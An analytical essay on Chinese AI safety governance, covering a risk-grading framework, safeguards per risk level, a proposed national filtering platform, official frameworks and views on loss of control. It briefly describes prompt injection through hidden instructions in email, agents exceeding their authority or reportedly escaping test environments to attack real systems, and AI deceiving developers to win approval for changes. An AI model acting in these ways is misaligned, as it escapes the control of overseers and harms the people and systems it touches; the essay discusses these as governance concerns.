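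Qi and Fang have since tried another approach with Li Zewei. In *生成式人工智能系统的安全风险评估框架构建研究* ("Construction of Safety Risk Assessment Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems"), the three write that regulators still lack a scientific and uniform basis for grading risks. Their framework assesses the faithfulness of a system's output, its spread through society and the government's capacity to respond. It also considers how far users rely on the system and how often they check it, and treats heavy reliance with little checking as high risk. This is a better way to handle hidden errors, but the framework has not been tested on a large scale, and its medical example consists of qualitative judgements that the three call exploratory.

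### Catastrophic risk

The matrix in the 2026 paper's overview diagram has a row for catastrophic impact and an "extremely high" grade, but the working version leaves out both. Jia and colleagues explain that LLMs still run in controlled environments, where their behaviour and the extent of their effects are predictable. They leave catastrophic risks to specialists, who would assess each in its own setting, outside ordinary regulation.

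The group last revised the paper in September 2025. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The models involved were not well controlled or very predictable, though the break-in was not a catastrophe.

Keeping catastrophic risks out of the matrix is still reasonable, because five scores from 1 to 9 are a poor guide to events that nobody has seen. But the paper gives no threshold at which the specialists should step in, so an operator could grade a system as medium and never call them. Also, none of the 28 listed types clearly covers an agent that exceeds its authority with no attacker involved, which Fang later called the central feature of derived security. The nearest type concerns a model that answers questions beyond its competence without indicating its limits. However, the cases end in 2024, and the group allows experts to add new kinds of risk as they appear.

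### Safeguards for each level

The paper's technical recommendations depend less on the formula than one might expect. The level usually follows from where an organisation uses a model and what the model can do there.

| Risk | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and limits of ability | Medicine and justice: compulsory real-time checks against authoritative sources | News and information searches: references and confidence ratings | Creative writing: optional checks |
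| Bias | Hiring and credit: corrected data, fairness constraints and audits of outputs | General chat: training on human feedback | Specialist uses: prevention of particular abuses |
| Privacy | Health records: strong protection such as differential privacy | Ordinary personal data: legal compliance and removal of identifying details | No personal data: measures against accidental disclosure |
| Training contamination | Critical infrastructure: full checks on the model, data and software suppliers | Standard checks on data sources and software components | Version control and data cleaning |
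| Adversarial examples and prompt manipulation | Models that can take actions: analysis of meaning, detection of unusual behaviour and strict permissions | Public services: detection of hidden malicious intent | Internal tools: rules and keyword filters |
| Service abuse and information theft | Critical services: continuous monitoring of requests | Emergency response plans | No separate measure |

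Differential privacy adds a measured amount of noise during training, so that no single person's record has much effect on the finished model. This reduces the chance of a leak but usually makes the model less accurate. The group also recommends watermarks for every model that serves outside users. These hidden marks help an owner identify and trace a stolen or misused model, but they do not prevent theft.

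Most of the measures are sensible, and an organisation could adopt them without accepting the scoring system. Strict permissions for models that can take actions also fit Fang's later rule that an AI system must not expand its own permissions.

The advice on internal tools is weaker. Keyword filters miss harmful requests phrased in unfamiliar words, and a tool that only employees use may still read material from outside. If an office assistant summarises incoming email, an attacker can hide instructions in a message without access to the tool. The paper lists this attack among its 28 types, so such an assistant should get at least the protection it recommends for public services.

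## Advice on national supervision of AI and views on AGI since 2023

The last recommendations in the 2026 paper are for the state. Two CAE consulting projects helped fund the research. The Chinese funding note of Jia and colleagues lists them as a study of a "safety hoop" for supervising large models nationally (2025-XZ-08) and one on LLM compliance in Guangdong province (2024-GD-04). The English note swaps the numbers, but the Chinese version is almost certainly right, because Li, Qi and Fang also give 2025-XZ-08 for the safety hoop project.

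Neither paper names the leader of either project. The safety hoop comes from Fang's book, so his ideas probably shaped the national study, but he may not have led it. Both papers use the term only in the funding note, and neither explains how a national hoop would work or gives advice specific to Guangdong. The closest proposal to a national restraint is a shared safety platform suggested by Jia and colleagues.

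The 2026 paper lists Fang at Guangzhou University and at a Ministry of Education laboratory for trustworthy distributed computing in Beijing. In these research posts, he can advise on rules but not make them.

### Liability, standards and company oversight

Jia and colleagues want China to speed up work on a dedicated AI law that would set out everyone's duties, in particular who is responsible when AI causes harm in a high-risk setting. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic assistant from a software firm that built it on another company's model. The assistant overlooks an allergy, the doctor follows its advice and the patient is injured. The doctor, the hospital and both companies can blame one another, and even the model's developer may be unable to explain why the assistant gave that advice.

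Other Chinese scientists have raised the same problem. According to Zhao and colleagues, Chen Xiaoping, who directs a robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, told the July 2026 forum in Beijing that responsibility becomes blurred when opaque models gain the ability to act. In *生成式AI加速演进，新挑战怎么防* ("Generative AI is evolving faster: how to guard against new challenges"), Ma Jun (2026) reported that Wu Jiangxing, another CAE academician, said in January 2026 that industries such as power and finance would not dare to adopt AI widely until they knew how much damage its mistakes could do and who would be liable.

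China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, includes the law's first article on AI. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, in *构建多方协同治理格局* ("Building a system of multi-party governance"), explains that the article supports research and calls for ethical norms, risk monitoring and new methods of supervision. It does not settle who pays when an AI system causes harm, so there is still a case for a separate law. In medicine, Li, Qi and Fang found no clear rules on the limits of use, patients' consent or liability for accidents. They also thought that regulators needed more technical staff, which a new law alone would not provide.

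The second proposal is a set of graded standards for safety technology, testing and management, with stricter demands where the risk is higher. Jia and colleagues argue that the United States, the European Union and China are all moving towards this approach despite their different politics. Graded standards may be a good idea, but some of the supporting detail is wrong. Jia and colleagues write that the United States downgraded the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework from a compulsory standard to voluntary guidance, but it has been voluntary since its publication in 2023. Li, Qi and Fang write that the EU reclassified chatbots as high-risk, but the EU's AI Act classifies a chatbot mainly by its purpose, such as selecting job applicants.

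China already has a national standard for generative AI services. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it in *Cybersecurity Technology*. The translators doubted that regulators could enforce its stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. More detailed grades would not solve that problem. Li, Qi and Fang suggest giving regulators better auditing technology and using regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new systems under controlled conditions.

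Jia and colleagues recommend that companies working in high-risk fields have independent ethics and safety bodies. They also want companies to consider safety in product development and staff appraisals, and every organisation working on LLMs to share information about threats. They do not say who would appoint the members of an oversight body or whether it could stop a product launch. Management could ignore or close a body that lacked such powers. Li, Qi and Fang cite Google's outside AI ethics board, which the company announced in 2019 and dissolved about a week later.

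The paper also proposes a national test environment and regular exercises in which some teams attack AI systems and others defend them. These are meant to test whether security tools work and to train people who understand both technology and governance. This is one of the stronger proposals, because a filter can pass a document review and still fail against a skilled attacker. The exercises would also test the restraints Fang now recommends if they gave agents opportunities to exceed their permissions.

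### A shared national platform

Jia and colleagues want the responsible government departments to lead the building of a national safety platform for LLMs that would offer content filtering, risk detection and compliance audits to the whole industry. They make the proposal in one sentence, without saying who would pay, whether companies would have to use the platform or whether their users' conversations would pass through it.

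In one possible design, a small company's chatbot sends each request to the platform, which checks it for known attacks. The chatbot then sends its draft answer for a second check. When somebody finds a new way to trick one chatbot, the operator adds a defence that protects every company on the platform. Emergency response centres like the one Fang used to run pool reports of attacks for a similar reason.

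The platform would help small firms most, since they can rarely afford a security team. Zhou Hui (2024), in *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* ("Platform governance of safety risks from AI foundation models"), finds that self-governance by model companies has problems including a shortage of computing power for tests and a bias towards their own interests. A public platform could provide the computing power and would have no AI product of its own to sell. Zhou instead proposes using pressure, incentives and better resources to make the companies govern themselves well.

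The main technical objection is that a shared platform creates a single point of failure. If 100 companies each run their own filter, each filter misses 5 per cent of attacks, and the misses are unrelated, an attack succeeds at five companies on average. A better national filter that misses only 2 per cent would cut the average to two. However, any attack that beats the national filter works at all 100 companies, and an attacker would need about 50 attempts to find one. Real companies' filters resemble one another and often miss the same attacks, so the difference would be smaller.

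Li, Qi and Fang describe this danger for models rather than for the platform. They argue that if many organisations depend on models with the same flaw, one failure can spread quickly through the whole system. Their example is a group of financial firms whose shared AI system leads them all to make the same trades at once. A common filter could fail in the same way, and it could also encourage companies to stop doing their own checks.

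Jia and colleagues give a partial answer in the 2026 paper. They call the platform's services "basic" and separately recommend several layers of defence for high-risk applications. If companies kept their own checks, a failure of the platform would do less damage. But the small firms that most need the platform are the least able to maintain such checks.

A platform that filters content could also be used for censorship, since the same equipment can block bomb-making instructions and questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", so a national filter that enforced Chinese rules would have to block both. Users might not know whether an answer had been blocked for safety or political reasons. The filter would also be likely to block too much, which Fang has admitted was common with the Great Firewall,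 and this would affect every product connected to it.

Jia and colleagues do not discuss this objection. Giving companies attack-detection software to run on their own computers could reduce the problem, since no central operator would see their users' conversations. The companies would still have to censor, but the safety service would not depend on a central censorship channel. A separate body should also do the compliance audits, since an operator that both filters and audits has a reason to overlook its own filter's mistakes.

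### Comparison with official policy

China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 in September 2024. Its principles and safety guidelines apply mainly to the private sector, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA. The consultancy Asia Growth Partners reports in *AI Safety Governance Framework* that the framework lists adversarial attacks among AI's inherent risks, along with bias and poor interpretability.

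The 2026 paper puts them under application security, whereas the official framework, like Fang's 2025 book, starts from the weakness in the technology. Both classifications are reasonable, but a regulator might focus on the developer who sold a fragile model if a misread stop sign counts as an inherent fault, and on the attacker and the system's operator if it counts as an application fault. An AI law that assigned liability would have to deal with both kinds of fault.

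Officials have kept to the first view. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau director at the Cyberspace Administration of China, listed five kinds of AI risk at a press conference, according to Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) ("Cyberspace Administration: AI currently faces five main safety risks"). The first was the technology's inherent fragility, including that a tiny change to an input can produce a wrong result. The others were sudden jumps in capability, agents with extensive permissions, misuse, and "technological hegemony", by which Wang meant foreign export controls and the spread of foreign values through training data.

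Under the second heading, Wang warned of an "extreme" risk of losing control and mentioned agents that had escaped test environments and attacked real systems. The 2026 paper had left catastrophic risks to specialists, but Fang's talk that November was much closer to Wang's position. Wang spoke first, so Fang's talk cannot have influenced Wang's list, though the July break-in at Hugging Face may have influenced both.

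The authorities published version 3.0 of the framework during the national cybersecurity week in September 2026. It keeps the earlier sequence of classifying risks, responding with technology and governing comprehensively, according to Economic Daily's *以安全治理护航人工智能产业创新* (2026) ("Safety governance to protect innovation in the AI industry"). The 2026 paper from Fang's group follows much the same sequence, but version 1.0 of the framework came out nine months before the group submitted the paper, so the similarity is poor evidence that the group influenced the state.

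President Xi Jinping also called for AI to be "safe and controllable" at the 2026 World AI Conference, in a speech quoted by People's Daily in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) ("Speeding up a safe and controllable system of AI development"). Fang's advice fits this aim, as does that of many other Chinese scientists. Neither the academy projects nor the papers they funded show that officials adopted a proposal because Fang made it.

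### AGI and human-machine relations

There is little record of Fang's own statements on AGI since 2023. The clearest evidence of his views is his November 2026 talk, in which he argued that an agent can be dangerous without being conscious. That argument does not require AGI either, since an agent that is good only at breaking into computers could do serious damage.

In their joint paper, Li, Qi and Fang write that as AI becomes more autonomous and general, evaluators should examine how a system makes decisions and learns, as well as what it produces. They propose checking whether its objectives match human values, whether it remains safe as it continues to learn, and whether people can predict its new abilities. These are sensible aims, and Fang's ban on an AI system rewriting its ultimate goal would need the first check. The paper describes the checks as future research and gives no method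 for carrying them out.

Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and winner of the Turing Award, has put more emphasis on loss of control than Fang has. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article in Science that Yao co-wrote, warned of an irreversible loss of human control and even human extinction. It called on governments to set policies in advance that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain levels of ability. The 2026 paper that Fang co-wrote does not include policies that take effect in this way.

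By November 2026 the difference had narrowed. Yao had also signed a statement in Beijing in March 2024 opposing AI systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval, or that unduly increase their own power. Fang's rules against self-approved evolution and self-sustaining expansion overlap with much of this. The Beijing statement also ruled out systems that deceive their developers, which none of Fang's four rules expressly forbids. That omission matters because a system that can mislead its supervisors may get their approval for changes they do not understand.

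Human approval can also fail without any deception. Li, Qi and Fang describe how people hand work to AI to save effort and mistake fluent, confident answers for expertise. After a run of good answers, people check less and the system takes a larger part in decisions. They write that vigilance falls exponentially with use, but present no measurements of their own.

For example, a doctor might use an AI assistant that is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, check 80 per cent of its answers and catch every error in those. Errors would then get through in 1 per cent of cases (5 per cent of the unchecked 20 per cent). If a later version were wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, but the doctor by then checked just 10 per cent of its answers, errors would get through in 1.8 per cent of cases, and patients would be worse off even though the assistant had improved.

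The same could happen to an engineer who has to approve each new version of an AI system, as Fang's rule on self-improvement requires. After 50 harmless updates, the engineer may approve the next one without testing it. Regulators could guard against this by occasionally submitting a version with a known fault to see whether the engineer rejects it.
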